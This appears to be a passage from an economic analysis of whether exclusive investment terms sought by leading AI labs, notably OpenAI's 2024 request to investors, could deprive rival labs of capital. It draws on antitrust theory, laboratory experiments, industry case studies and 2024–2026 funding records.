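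A single investor outside the agreement could defeat it. That investor would be like Fumagalli and Motta's free shop, which grows because it alone can buy cheaply. A venture fund that refuses to sign has an attractive investment almost to itself and can raise more money from its own backers. If any one investor can raise the full $30 billion, the leader needs all ten signatures, and every investor knows that its refusal would save the rival. None would sign for less than $1 billion, and the last one could ask for much more. A stock market listing also undermines the agreement, since a leader can't sign contracts with everyone who might buy shares. How much capital AI developers could find is an empirical question.

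Exclusion also depends on the rival needing a great deal of money to survive. Ramseyer and Rasmusen stress that naked exclusion makes sense only if the rival might go out of business, because a weakened rival will still compete for customers. A lab that fails to raise $30 billion might train a smaller model, specialise in one kind of customer or raise the money in stages. Stages help because each round needs fewer investors. As the last row of the table shows, if $10 billion is enough to reach the next milestone, two unsigned investors can provide it, so the leader has to sign nine of the ten to prevent that. Staging is less useful if the early investors expect the later rounds to fail, because they would be funding a lab that never reaches the frontier.

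In AI, this minimum scale depends partly on how much the leaders spend. When they spend more on compute, a lab that wants to match them has to find more money too, which raises *F* in the formula. A more intense race therefore makes it easier to starve rivals of capital, unless the supply of capital grows as fast as the cost of competing.

Investors must also be unable to coordinate, and the analogy with customers is weakest here because investors often fund companies as a group, which requires them to talk to each other. The rival can also help them coordinate by asking for commitments that bind only if they total at least $30 billion, so that no investor risks being the only one to commit. This is the leader's 77-signature trick in reverse. Landeo and Spier (2009) tested the theory in a laboratory, in a paper also titled *Naked Exclusion*, and found that communication between buyers made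 exclusion less likely if the seller had to offer everyone the same terms.

A rival that is already in business can make competing offers. Rasmusen and colleagues assumed that the competitor arrives only after customers have signed, whereas xAI and Anthropic were already looking for money when OpenAI made its request in 2024. Spector studied the case in which both companies can make offers from the start. He found that an outcome without exclusion always exists, and that exclusion is generally less likely than when the rival arrives late, though still possible if the contracts are simple and the terms differ between customers. In the investor example, a rival facing closure could sell its shares more cheaply and double each investor's gain to $2 billion. The leader would then have to pay $12 billion for six signatures, twice as much as before.

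Finally, exclusive contracts can starve a rival only if investors keep to them. Ramseyer and Rasmusen note that a buyer can often break an exclusive contract, pay for the seller's loss and still be better off. In their example, a shop paying the monopoly price could instead buy from a newcomer at $10, pay $225 in damages and still double its surplus from $112.50 to $225. An investor might make the same calculation, and a lab would have trouble proving how much it lost because one fund backed a competitor.

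Even without an enforceable contract, an investor might stay loyal to the leader in the hope of joining its next funding round. Suppose the investor expects to buy $11 billion worth of the leader's shares for $10 billion next year, and believes it would lose that chance by backing a rival. Backing the rival would then mean giving up $1 billion, exactly what the investor would gain from the rival in the example. The leader still pays the full price for exclusivity, but it does so by selling shares at a discount, and the payment isn't written into any contract.

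### Exclusivity as protection for shared know-how

Exclusive contracts also have uses that harm competitors only incidentally or not at all. Ramseyer and Rasmusen give the example of law firms, where partners at the same firm cannot work for both Apple and Samsung when the two sue each other over patents. Exclusivity can also prevent a shop from passing one supplier's marketing plans to another, or from using one supplier's advertising to attract customers and then selling them somebody else's goods. Some exclusive contracts are sales of something scarce. Only one product can occupy a given place on a shelf, and a data centre reserved for one lab can't train another lab's model at the same time.

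A common defence of exclusivity is that it encourages companies to invest in a relationship. Ramseyer and Rasmusen offer an example in which a product is worth 16 to a retailer and costs any supplier 12 to make. One supplier could spend 4 in advance to cut its cost to 6. Without exclusivity, the retailer can threaten to buy elsewhere for 12, so the two settle on a price of 9, halfway between 6 and 12. The supplier then earns 3, less than the 4 it spent. With exclusivity, the retailer cannot buy elsewhere, so the price rises to 11, halfway between 6 and 16. The supplier then earns 5, more than it spent, and Ramseyer and Rasmusen conclude that it would be willing to invest.

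But exclusivity also raises what the supplier earns if it doesn't invest. Its cost stays at 12 and the price is 14, so it earns 2. If it invests, it earns 5 but spends 4, which leaves only 1. With or without the exclusive contract, investing adds 3 to the supplier's earnings and costs 4, so the contract doesn't change the decision.

Segal and Whinston (2000), in *Exclusive Contracts and Protection of Investments*, showed that, in general, when the parties can renegotiate, exclusivity has no effect on an investment that is valuable only within their relationship, but does affect one that changes what the buyer could gain by dealing with somebody else. De Meza and Selvaggi (2007), in *Exclusive contracts foster relationship-specific investment*, disputed the first finding, arguing that exclusivity can also encourage investments valuable only within the relationship, depending on the kind of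 investment and how the parties bargain.

The benign account of AI investment deals doesn't depend on who is right about internal investments. When a lab explains its research plans to an investor, it shares information that would be very useful to a rival, and Segal and Whinston do find that exclusivity has an effect in that situation. A lab that expects its investor to advise a competitor will tell the investor less. The investor will then find it harder to judge whether the lab is spending its money well, and may pay less for the shares. A promise of exclusivity could let the lab speak more freely.

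A lab that wanted to protect its secrets would write a different contract from one that wanted to starve a rival of capital. It would want a promise from every investor who sees its plans, however small, but would have no reason to restrict the others and could release anyone who gave up access. Each promise would be useful by itself. A lab trying to starve a rival would go to the investors with the most money, whether or not they had seen anything confidential, and their promises would have little effect until enough of them had signed.

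OpenAI's terms, as Altman described them, and Anthropic's limits on its bankers both look like ways to protect secrets. A request that investors avoid five named companies looks less like one, unless it applied only to investors with access to confidential information. But the request would have been a weak way to deprive rivals of capital, since it had no legal force and exempted existing investments.

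Even a clause that a lab writes only to protect its secrets can reduce a rival's funding. If six of the ten investors in the example would rather keep their information rights than fund the rival, the rival is $6 billion short.

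## What exclusivity did in other industries

In theory, a leader that asks for exclusive promises may get all the signatures it needs for almost nothing, or it may get none. Economists have looked for evidence mainly by paying students to play a simplified version of the game and by estimating what exclusive contracts did in markets with good sales records. Very little of this work is about investors, so most of it applies to AI funding only by analogy.

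### Laboratory tests

Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, had 198 students in Copenhagen play a version of naked exclusion with one established seller and two buyers. If both buyers turned down the seller's payment, a competitor entered the market, and each buyer earned 500 points and the seller 50. If either buyer accepted, the competitor stayed out, each buyer earned 165 points plus any payment it had accepted, and the seller earned 500 points minus what it had paid. Before any payment, exclusion therefore reduced each buyer's earnings by 335 points and raised the seller's by 450, enough to compensate one buyer in full but not both.

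No student played the competitor, because the researchers assumed it would enter whenever entry was profitable. Each student played 20 rounds with changing partners. The researchers varied how the seller made its offers.

| How the seller made its offers | How often exclusion occurred | Average total payment when it did | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount to both buyers, at once | 53% | 286 points | 143 points |
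| Different amounts, at once | 59% | 254 points | 166 points |
| One buyer after the other, first offer public | 81% | 248 points | 214 points |
| One buyer after the other, first offer secret | 74% | 261 points | 194 points |

In theory, a seller who could offer the buyers different amounts would always succeed by paying one of them slightly more than 335 points. In practice, these sellers did not succeed significantly more often than sellers who had to treat the buyers equally. About a quarter of their offers followed the theory, with a full payment to one buyer and almost nothing for the other. Those offers earned sellers 119 points on average, compared with 183 for the rest, because the payment used up most of the gain. Approaching the buyers one after the other worked much better.

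Sequential exclusion should also have cost the seller almost nothing, because the first buyer knows that the seller can sign the second instead. But the students who played first buyers almost never took less than 35 points, and sellers offered them more than 180 on average. When the first buyer refused, the seller often offered the second more than 335 points. Even then, 25% to 30% of second buyers refused, although refusing left them worse off. Boone and colleagues compare this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other often rejects a low offer, even though both then get nothing. The published version, *Naked exclusion in the lab* (2014), reports that the theory fits the students' behaviour much better once it allows for buyers being more likely to sign when they are offered more.

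Participants in this experiment lost little money by acting on pride, since 35 points were worth less than ten euro cents. A fund manager who turned down a profitable offer out of irritation would have to explain it to the fund's backers.

Still, a lab raising money usually negotiates with investors separately, and separate negotiations favoured the seller in the experiment. If investors behaved like the students, a leading lab would get more of them to sign that way than by making everyone an offer at once, but it would have to give the early signers something valuable. When exclusion succeeded, sellers typically spent more than half of what it was worth to them. Boone and colleagues argue that competition authorities should be suspicious of a company that staggers its exclusive contracts, because a company that only wanted to protect an investment would have no reason to stagger them. That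 inference is weaker in finance, where companies often talk to investors one after another anyway.

The buyers in Copenhagen could not talk to each other, but Landeo and Spier's 2009 experiment let some buyers exchange non-binding messages before deciding. Buyers who couldn't communicate often failed to refuse together, even when the seller had to offer both the same payment. In that case, communication made exclusion less likely and forced sellers to offer more. It protected buyers less well when sellers could offer unequal payments. Sellers then more often paid one buyer well and the other little if the buyers could talk. Talking helps investors who would otherwise misjudge each other, but it may not stop a leading developer from paying some of them to accept exclusivity.

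Landeo and Spier also found that buyers signed more often when offers came from a student than when the same pattern of offers came from a computer. *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo 2015) suggests that people may feel some obligation to a person who makes them a fair offer, and none to a competitor they never meet. In a follow-up experiment that Landeo describes, another student played the competitor and could send messages to the buyers. Exclusion became less common and sellers made more generous offers. Fundraising is closer to the follow-up experiment, because the founders of a rival lab can make their own case to investors.

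The effect of secrecy is less clear. Landeo and Spier found that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude profitably, while Boone and colleagues found no significant effect of secrecy when the seller approached buyers one after another. Secrecy matters for AI because investors often can't see what a lab has offered other investors.

*An experimental study of exclusive contracts* (Smith, 2011) found that the number of buyers made no significant difference to the likelihood of exclusion. Exclusion became less likely when the seller needed a larger fraction of the buyers to sign, and when the buyers could talk to each other. Investors differ in size, so the nearest equivalent to the fraction of buyers is the fraction of the available money that a leader has to tie up. The finding on the number of buyers fits the earlier arithmetic for AI investors, in which dividing the same money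 among more funds gave the rival no extra protection.

### Beer, cars and video games

Outside lab experiments, economists have mostly studied manufacturers that sign exclusive deals with distributors or shops, often in the beer industry. In a 1990s lawsuit, plaintiffs accused the American brewer Anheuser-Busch of requiring distributors to carry only its products. Such a requirement could leave smaller brewers with no way to get their beer into shops.

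In *Diagnosing Foreclosure due to Exclusive Dealing*, Asker (2015) looked for this effect in Chicago's beer market in 1994, where some distributors worked for a single brewer and others carried competing brands. He estimated what drinkers would buy and how companies would behave under both arrangements, and found no sign that exclusivity was shutting competitors out. Other research on beer is mixed. Boone and colleagues cite a study by Slade in which exclusive contracts made consumers worse off, and work by Sass and earlier papers by Asker in which consumers gained.

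The evidence from cars is more troubling, because exclusive dealing can make it expensive for a new carmaker to enter the market. In *Exclusive Dealing as a Barrier to Entry?*, Nurski and Verboven (2016) studied the European market, where carmakers often forbid their dealers to sell other brands. In a summary of the research, they put the average share of exclusive dealers at about 70%. A new carmaker that can't use existing showrooms has to build its own dealer network.

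Nurski and Verboven estimated how much buyers value a nearby dealer and an exclusive one, then simulated the car market without exclusivity. In the simulation, sales moved from the large European manufacturers to smaller entrants. Consumers gained mainly because more dealers near them stocked the car they wanted, and much less because prices fell. No manufacturer had a reason to insist on exclusivity on its own, although the industry as a whole could profit from it. A newcomer has trouble finding dealers when nearly all of them are exclusive, because it can't sell through other brands' dealers as it could if only one brand required exclusivity.

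The same could happen with capital. A single lab that demands exclusivity only prevents its own investors from funding other labs. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all demanded it, a new lab would have to find investors with no stake in any of the three, and those might all be too small to fund it. This was far from the case in 2026, when many firms held shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Video games show that exclusivity can also help newcomers. *Vertical Integration and Exclusivity in Platform and Two-Sided Markets* (Lee, 2013) studied the American console market between 2000 and 2005. Sony's PlayStation 2 was the established machine, and Microsoft's Xbox and Nintendo's GameCube were the challengers. Some games ran on only one console because its maker either owned them or had signed an exclusive contract for them.

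Lee modelled which consoles and games people bought and which consoles software companies wrote for, then simulated the same years with no exclusive games. In the simulation, console sales rose by 7%, game sales rose by 58%, and consumers were $1.5 billion better off. But in Lee (2007), a working-paper version of the study, the incumbent was the only console maker to gain. An exclusive hit gives customers a reason to choose a challenger's console when they would otherwise have little reason to buy anything but the most popular one.

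Prieger and Hu examined the same three consoles and found that one additional exclusive game barely increased demand for a console. Both results could be right, because one more title in a large catalogue may matter very little, while removing every exclusive title at once changes how the consoles differ.

OpenAI's early exclusive deal with Microsoft is a partial parallel in AI. It gave OpenAI, a much smaller challenger to Google, its own supercomputer, and that hardware was the scarce part of the deal. An exclusive game makes a console distinctive because players can't get it elsewhere, but one investor's money buys the same chips as another's. A small lab therefore gains little from being its investor's only AI company, unless the investor also provides computing power or advice that would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

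### Venture capital and patent races

Two studies deal with finance directly, though neither examines a company asking its investors to avoid a rival.

Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu (2010), in *Networking as a Barrier to Entry*, studied whether established venture capital funds keep other funds out of their local markets. Venture funds often invest together and bring one another into deals. Where local funds had closer ties of this kind, fewer outsiders entered. A one-standard-deviation increase in those ties, roughly the difference between an average market and a well-connected one, was associated with about a third less entry. Outsiders who already had a relationship with a local fund entered more easily, but the other local funds then stopped sharing deals with any fund that had helped them. The established funds seem to have profited by paying startups less for their stakes.

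Financiers evidently don't need a contract to exclude others, since the fear of losing a place in future deals can be enough. The comparison with AI labs is limited, though, because an outside fund may need a local partner to hear about promising startups, whereas every large investor already knows who the leading AI labs are. Even in the well-connected markets, most of the entry still happened.

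In *Cash Breeds Success*, Schroth and Szalay (2010) modelled a race for a patent in which companies raise research money from an investor who can't check how hard they work. A company that has promised most of the prize to its investor has less reason to work for it, so outside money is a poor substitute for the company's own. Schroth and Szalay predicted that a company would be more likely to win if it had more cash and assets before the race, and if its rivals had less. American drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999 fitted the prediction.

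So a leader has a motive to keep its rivals poor, if it can. The drug evidence should be read with care, because a company may be rich as a result of already being good at finding drugs. The evidence also concerns only who wins. Since raising one company's odds lowers another's, Schroth and Szalay's result would look the same whether the companies together spent more or less on research.

### Uber and Lyft

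The closest precedent for OpenAI's 2024 request comes from ride-hailing. By the first half of 2014, Uber and Lyft had each raised a little over $300 million, according to Business Insider's *Uber Is Raising A Massive Round Of Funding*. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, told a conference that Uber handled ten times as many trips as Lyft. He thought equal funding would not be enough because the bigger company spends its money faster, and said Uber needed a cash advantage.

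Kalanick later told Vanity Fair that he had let Lyft's potential investors know Uber would be raising money immediately after Lyft. He wanted them to know this "before you decide whether you want to invest in them", according to the passage reprinted in Fortune's *Why Uber's CEO Was Right to Kneecap Lyft's Fundraising* (2014). He did not mention asking anyone to sign a promise, but investors could infer that they might lose the chance to buy Uber's shares if they backed Lyft.

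Ron Zeghibe, the chairman of the taxi app Hailo, went further and said that Uber's investment terms let investors in only if they did not fund its rivals, according to The Next Web's *Hailo Chairman* (2014). Uber had not commented when the article appeared, and Zeghibe had a reason to blame Uber, since Hailo had just abandoned the American market. As with OpenAI ten years later, it is unclear whether Uber made this a formal condition or only hinted at it.

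Lyft still raised $250 million after setting out to raise $150 million, its co-founder John Zimmer said in Business Insider's *LYFT COFOUNDER*. He suggested that Uber's calls showed it was worried about Lyft's success. His account doesn't show whether Lyft would have raised more, or sold its shares at a better price, if Kalanick had left its investors alone.

Two years later, Lyft's position looked less secure. In June 2016 it was working with the investment bank Qatalyst Partners on its options, including a possible sale, according to Fortune's *Uber, Lyft Settlement Did Not Require Either Side to Pay* (2016). But it stayed independent, and that September Fortune (2016) reported that Lyft had expanded successfully in several cities. Uber still had about 80% of the American market, and had tried and failed to buy Lyft. Investors also kept funding Lyft. Its *Amended and Restated Investors’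 Rights Agreement* (2018) lists ten classes of preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, from Series Seed to Series I. Both companies eventually went public.

Meanwhile, large investors became less willing to back only one ride-hailing company. In December 2015, Lyft formed an alliance with Didi Kuaidi in China, GrabTaxi in Southeast Asia and Ola in India. The same day, Fortune's *Uber and Its Rivals Now Have a Big Investor in Common* (2015) reported that Uber and some of its competitors shared a major backer. Six months later, Uber and Didi had at least four investors in common, including BlackRock and Tiger Global, according to Fortune's *What Happens When Investors Back Rival Companies (Like Uber and Didi)?* (2016). By then, funding rounds of more than a billion dollars had become routine in ride-hailing.

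Uber had not managed to cut off Lyft's funding, and Fortune noted that Uber was spending more to defend its position as Lyft expanded. Uber might well have spent that money whatever Kalanick had told investors in 2014. Still, the episode doesn't support the idea that asking investors for loyalty makes a race less intense. Uber raised money partly to outspend Lyft, and Lyft survived and kept competing.

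Lyft was also much easier to fund than a frontier AI lab. The $150 million it wanted in 2014 would have paid for less than two days of Anthropic's computing at its summer 2026 rate. A company that needs so little can quickly replace a nervous investor, so the fact that Lyft found money is only weak evidence that an AI lab in the same position would.

### Why most of the evidence concerns distribution

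In all these settings, how much exclusivity shut others out depended on the alternatives that remained. Lyft found willing investors, and some outside venture funds got in through a local partner. Exclusivity probably held back newcomers most in the European car market, where most dealers were already tied to a manufacturer.

Economists know more about exclusive deals for beer and cars than about exclusive investment deals, largely because sales leave better records. A researcher can observe which brands people bought, where and at what price, and estimate what they would have bought under other arrangements. Companies usually negotiate their contracts in private, as Landeo points out, and an investor who decides against funding a company rarely announces the reason. Court cases sometimes make exclusive contracts public, but the American cases Landeo lists concern products such as credit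 cards, artificial teeth and snuff. Even on distribution, the evidence is limited. Landeo quotes a 2008 review by Lafontaine and Slade, who thought there were too few studies to support definite claims. Uber's approach to Lyft's investors is unusually easy to document because Kalanick described it to a magazine.

Exclusive deals with investors should shut out newcomers less effectively than exclusive deals with car dealers, because a newcomer can replace one investor's money with another's but may find no substitute for a showroom in the right part of town. However, delay may do more damage in AI. A carmaker without a dealer in one city can still sell in others and try again the next year. A lab that loses six months looking for money may lose its place in the queue for chips, and by the time it can train its next model, its competitors may have released a better one.

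## Whether rival AI developers were short of money

After OpenAI's 2024 request, Anthropic and xAI, the two companies on the list that were already training large language models, raised many times what they had raised before. If the request had left OpenAI's rivals short of money, they should have raised less, or raised it late or on poor terms.

### The five companies on OpenAI's list

By October 2024, Anthropic had raised at least $4.5 billion, counting only Amazon's first $4 billion and the 2021 and 2023 venture rounds listed in KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. It then raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, $13 billion that September and another $95 billion in two rounds by May 2026. In November 2026 it sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised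 $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic had more trouble raising money before the request than after it. More than 20 venture firms turned it down in its early days, and many saw it as a science project, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). Its first backers came largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to direct philanthropy. Menlo Ventures later raised a special fund to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $18 billion. Matt Murphy, the partner responsible, spent 30 to 45 days worrying that he would fail, because Anthropic would not let him show its financial forecasts to the pension funds he was asking for money. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 早期投资人深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese transcript of a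 podcast interview, includes his account. These investors hesitated because they doubted the business or could not examine it. A campaign for exclusivity might have hurt Anthropic more at that stage than it could in late 2024.

xAI had raised more than $11 billion by March 2025, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. OpenAI put this to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and xAI did not deny it. The court cited the fundraising when it found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, the kind of damage that a later award of money could not put right. In January 2026 xAI raised another $20 billion, having set out to raise $15 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI closes 20 billion dollar funding round*. Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX both took part, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reported. Both had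 also invested in OpenAI's October 2024 round, so whatever OpenAI asked of them, it did not keep them out of xAI.

The following month SpaceX announced a merger with xAI that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. By May xAI no longer existed as a separate company, according to headlines collected in DoNews' *xAI*. SpaceX's listing in June raised $75 billion. Some of that will pay for rockets and satellites, so the AI lab received less than the full amount. But in November SpaceX also arranged $44 billion of financing for Nvidia's next generation of AI chips, according to Udinmwen (2026), *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*.

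xAI seems to have had more difficulty keeping researchers and finding customers than raising money. All eleven people who founded it with Elon Musk had left by the end of March 2026. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, put its annualised revenue at $3.2 billion. SpaceX has since rented out more than 220,000 of its AI chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. A lab that could not afford chips would have none to spare, although the rent must be welcome.

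Safe Superintelligence had raised about $1 billion when OpenAI made its request. Siegler, a technology columnist, calculated in early 2025 that a round then under discussion would bring the total to about $3 billion and the valuation to about $32 billion. Rolfes still used that valuation in June 2026, when the company had no revenue. Three billion dollars is a lot for a company without a product, but leading labs spend $40 billion to $50 billion a year on computing, and at that rate it would last less than a month. Safe Superintelligence may not have wanted more, because it planned years of research before selling anything.

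Perplexity and Glean don't train frontier models and need much less money. Perplexity raised $500 million two months after the request, at about three times its valuation from the previous summer. Glean announced a $150 million round in June 2025.

| Company | Raised by October 2024 | Raised afterwards | Valuation around October 2024, and latest | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least $4.5 billion | $111.5 billion in four private rounds, then $81.3 billion from its listing | $18 billion; $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading | Amazon, Google, Lightspeed, GIC, Coatue, Sequoia |
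| xAI | About $6 billion | About $5 billion by March 2025 and $20 billion in January 2026; its new owner, SpaceX, then raised $75 billion from a listing | $24 billion; $250 billion within SpaceX | Valor, Fidelity, Nvidia, MGX, Qatar Investment Authority |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $1 billion | About $2 billion | $5 billion; $32 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Greenoaks |
| Perplexity | Under $500 million | At least $500 million | $3 billion; a reported $20 billion in September 2025 | IVP, Nvidia |
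| Glean | About $600 million | At least $150 million | $4.6 billion; $7.2 billion in June 2025 | Kleiner Perkins, Sequoia, Wellington |

Anthropic's limits on bankers have not kept OpenAI away from the leading banks either. Rolfes reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing a week after Anthropic did, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley leading it. Wang and Vinn report that the same two banks lead Anthropic's sale.

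### Investors who backed more than one lab

At least 95 investors held stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic by September 2026, according to a count by the data company PitchBook cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI had roughly 230 investors and Anthropic roughly 300, so about two-fifths of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's had also backed the other lab.

These figures include investors who bought their shares from employees or earlier backers. Such a purchase gives the lab no new money, so the number of funds that have financed both labs is probably lower. Anthropic's May 2026 round is better evidence, because that money went to the company. At least 13 of the 31 investors named in Anthropic's announcement also had stakes in OpenAI, according to NDTV.

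Many of the shared investors also put money into xAI. Fidelity, MGX and Nvidia have each backed all three labs. Since SpaceX listed, the overlap has spread to people who hold index funds and never chose to invest in it. Funds that track the indexes of the provider MSCI had to buy SpaceX shares within ten trading days under MSCI's rules, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). These funds can't promise to avoid a company that is in their index.

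A few venture firms did choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. NDTV lists Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital as backers of OpenAI but not Anthropic, and Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst as backers of Anthropic but not OpenAI. They may have done this without being asked, since venture firms traditionally backed one company in each field. Both labs benefited from this loyalty, so it didn't isolate either of them.

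The old custom still had some influence in 2023. Sound Ventures, which had already invested in OpenAI, asked both Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for permission before it backed Anthropic, and both agreed. But by October 2024, a large OpenAI investor had told The Information that an objection from OpenAI would not by itself stop an investment in a rival. Another person with knowledge of the request said that OpenAI would not punish investors who ignored it.

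### How exclusivity can finance a rival

An exclusive deal can also increase a competitor's funding. Investors who can't buy into one lab, and cloud companies that can't sell to it, still want a stake in AI and may fund another lab instead. Economists would call this displacement.

Suppose ten investors have $6 billion each and a leading lab wants $18 billion. Without exclusivity, $42 billion remains for a rival, whoever funds the leader. If the leader raises its $18 billion from three investors who promise not to fund rivals, the rival can still draw on $42 billion, because those three have nothing left to invest. But if the leader raises $3.6 billion from each of five investors on the same terms, those five have $12 billion left that they can't invest in the rival, which can then draw on only $30 billion.

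An exclusive deal deprives the rival of whatever money the leader's investors have left after investing in the leader. To leave a rival short of money, a leader would therefore take small sums from many rich investors. If it instead took everything a few investors had, exclusivity would deprive the rival of nothing more, because those investors would have no money left to give it.

This arithmetic treats the investors' budgets as fixed, but a company may increase its budget to invest in a second lab because another company has an exclusive deal with the first. Microsoft's exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI put Amazon and Google in that position, because they could neither win OpenAI as a customer nor offer its models to their own customers. Anthropic was free to work with both. By January 2025 they had invested a combined $10.55 billion in it, not far short of the $13.75 billion that OpenAI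 had received under its partnership with Microsoft.

Their commitments have since grown much larger. By October 2026 Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, according to KSL. In return, Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Google had committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic.

In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) gives two reasons why large technology companies make investments of this kind. They want insurance in case their own AI projects disappoint, and they want to counter similar deals by competitors, though only the second reason is displacement.

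Events after Microsoft's exclusivity loosened offer a rough way to separate the two explanations. If Amazon had backed Anthropic only because OpenAI was unavailable, it should have lost interest in Anthropic once it could invest in OpenAI. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, but in April it still promised Anthropic the additional $20 billion. Microsoft also bought a stake in Anthropic once it was less closely tied to OpenAI. So by 2026, the prospect of a large cloud customer was reason enough to fund a lab, with or without exclusivity.

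Displacement probably mattered more in 2023. Anthropic had no revenue when Menlo first invested that year, and venture firms were wary of it. Amazon's first $4 billion was several times what Anthropic had raised from venture funds. If Amazon had been able to sell OpenAI's models, it might have spent less on an unproven competitor. Microsoft's exclusive deal with OpenAI may well have helped Anthropic become OpenAI's best-financed independent rival.

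OpenAI's request to investors was less likely to have this effect. The only investors it might have kept out of OpenAI were those who wanted to stay free to fund its rivals, and they had many other labs to choose from.

### Developers beyond the reach of investors' promises

Google and Meta pay for their AI labs out of their own profits, so a venture fund's promise not to invest in rivals doesn't affect their funding. Google is also one of Anthropic's main sources of capital, so if another investor refused to fund Anthropic, it would still have a backer far richer than any venture firm.

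Leading Chinese labs have their own sources of money as well. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its research. Alibaba develops its Qwen models with money from its shopping and cloud businesses. An American investor's promise not to fund such companies would change little, since US Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 already restricted American investment in advanced Chinese AI.

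That left three large independent American labs that investors could in principle have cut off from funding, and two of them have since become much harder to cut off. xAI belongs to a listed company with other businesses. Anthropic can sell shares on the stock market, and its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网. OpenAI was still looking for private money. In September it was considering a round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion before a listing in 2027, according to 鲍 in *三家AI公司估值超5万亿美元、超过45年科技IPO首日估值总和，VC“分散投资”逻辑正在失效*. So by the end of 2026, OpenAI, which had asked investors to avoid its rivals, was the lab most exposed to a similar request from someone else.

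### Labs that left the frontier

Some well-funded labs dropped out of the race. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and built a chatbot called Pi. Pi attracted users but not much revenue. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. Inflection then turned to making AI systems for businesses.

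Adept, which was building AI that could operate ordinary software, had raised about $415 million. In June 2024, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team and licensed its technology. Adept said that if it had kept developing its own general models, it would have had to focus much of its attention on raising money.

Both labs gave up before October 2024, so OpenAI's request cannot have been the cause. Adept's explanation supports one part of the argument about exclusivity, that the cost of staying at the frontier can drive a lab out. It also suggests that high costs can do this even without a competitor's contracts.

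When these labs left, their leading researchers continued the work at Microsoft and Amazon, which had far more to spend. There were then two fewer independent developers, but the effort that went into advanced AI may not have fallen.

More exits are likely. Murphy counts over 70 new model developers, many of which raised $1 billion in their first large round and $2 billion or $3 billion in the next. He expects a few spectacular acquisitions and expects most of the other developers to end badly. If he is right, it will be very hard to tell whether any particular lab failed because investors had promised to avoid it or because it had so many competitors.

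### What the funding record leaves open

xAI might have raised even more without OpenAI's request, or raised the same amount on better terms. There is no second xAI, free of the request, to compare it with. The effect on price could be real and still be almost invisible. At a valuation of $230 billion including the new money, a company that raises $20 billion sells 8.7% of itself. If the request had lowered that valuation by a tenth, xAI would otherwise have had to sell only 7.8%. Its owners would have lost something, but xAI would have had the same $20 billion to spend on chips.

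xAI's round in January 2026 did exceed its target, which makes a serious shortage unlikely. A target is only weak evidence, though, because companies often set one that they expect to beat.

OpenAI's request was also too weak to test fairly whether exclusive contracts can leave an AI lab short of money, since OpenAI may not have had a single binding promise. Its rivals found money, but that is little evidence of what would happen if several of the largest investors signed enforceable promises.

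Money was also unusually easy to find. AI companies raised more than $407 billion in the first half of 2026, and more than half of it went to two of them, according to PitchBook figures cited in *Six Anthropic Backers Expect a $2 Trillion October Listing* (Smalera, 2026). A rival that lost one investor in such a market could soon find another. Funding on this scale was unprecedented. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before its listing and Uber roughly $20 billion, compared with more than $130 billion for Anthropic and $180 billion for OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

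The five companies on the list were not typical either. OpenAI presumably named them because they were already strong competitors, and strong companies are the most able to survive losing an investor. Funding records would also not include a researcher who gave up on starting a lab in 2024 and joined Google because investors did not want to upset OpenAI.

New labs may be especially vulnerable because a few venture firms control so much of the money. Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive raised about $25 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly a third of what all American venture firms raised, according to 鲍. That is too little to pay for a year of computing at the frontier, so these firms could not sustain a large lab by themselves, but it could start 25 labs with $1 billion each. If all three refused to back a new lab, its founders would have a harder time than Anthropic or xAI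 had in 2025. Murphy counted over 70 new developers, which suggests that such refusals were not common.

### If AI share prices fall

Investors' enthusiasm for AI had begun to look less secure by late November 2026. Wang and Vinn reported that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day and fell 8.5% on their second, amid a wider fall in AI stocks. SpaceX's shares had reached $201.80 in June and dropped below their listing price of $135 a month later. The research company Morningstar had valued SpaceX at $780 billion before the listing, less than half the valuation SpaceX was seeking.

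A large fall in Anthropic's valuation would make capital much more expensive for it. In the worst of Rolfes's scenarios, Anthropic keeps less than 35% of its revenue after paying the direct costs of its service, and the company would be worth $180 billion to $290 billion. In May it sold about 7% of itself to raise $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. To raise the same amount at $290 billion, it would have to sell about 22%.

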